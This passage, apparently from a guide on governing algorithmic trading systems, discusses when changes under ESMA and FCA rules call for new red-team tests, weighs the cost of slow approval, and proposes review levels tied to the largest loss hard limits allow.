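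| New data source | The threat model includes everyone who can alter the inputs | The threat model, and attacks through the new source |
| Changed reward | The system pursues the objective that the reviewer approved | Everything, starting with the formula |

ESMA's examples of changes that may call for new tests include retraining, new venues and replaced data feeds. ESMA doesn't list the reward by name, so a firm should add it to its own list. Many firms in the FCA's review already scrutinized an established algorithm as closely as a newly built one when they used it in a new market.

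A computer can rerun saved attacks overnight after every change. But developers have usually fixed the weaknesses those attacks exploited, so the testers also need time to search for new ones. A live loss larger than the worst one found in testing should also stop the system and reopen the review, because the red team must have missed something.

### When approval is slow

Traders will rightly object that a review takes time. Suppose a full review takes six weeks and costs 40,000 dollars in staff time, and the strategy would have earned 1,000 dollars on each of the 30 trading days. The review then costs the fund 70,000 dollars, including the lost profit. If the worst realistic loss is 200,000 dollars, the review is worth its cost only if it has at least a 35 per cent chance of preventing that loss. Few funds could honestly claim a chance that high, so on money alone this fund should choose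 a shorter review. If hard limits allowed a loss of 2 million dollars instead, a 3.5 per cent chance would be enough.

Slow approval can also make a fund less safe. A fix for a known fault may wait in the queue while the faulty version keeps trading, and developers who expect a six-week delay have a reason to describe their changes as minor. The fund can avoid much of this by letting monitoring staff immediately lower a limit, switch the system off or return to the last approved version, while anything that raises risk has to wait for approval. Switching off a hedging program can itself raise risk, so its objective statement should name the person who takes over the hedge.

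RTS 6 requires the depth of a review to be proportionate to the size of the change, and ESMA accepts that firms with simpler algorithms may test less. Lines of code are a poor measure of a change's size, since a single wrong sign can reverse an objective. The most the system can lose under its hard limits is a better measure.

| Largest loss the hard limits allow | Review |
|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | A second developer checks the formula against the code, and saved attacks run overnight |
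| $10,000 to $200,000 | An independent reviewer checks the objective, and testers search for new attacks for a week |
| Over $200,000 | A full review, with testers from outside the firm |

All three levels need a check for manipulation, because the harm to other traders doesn't depend on the fund's own possible loss. A system that passes this check can trade at the lowest level while a longer review continues, which recovers some of the profit lost by waiting and provides data on real costs. The fund should add up the possible losses of all systems that trade on the same signal. Otherwise a developer could avoid a full review by splitting one large strategy into thirty small ones.
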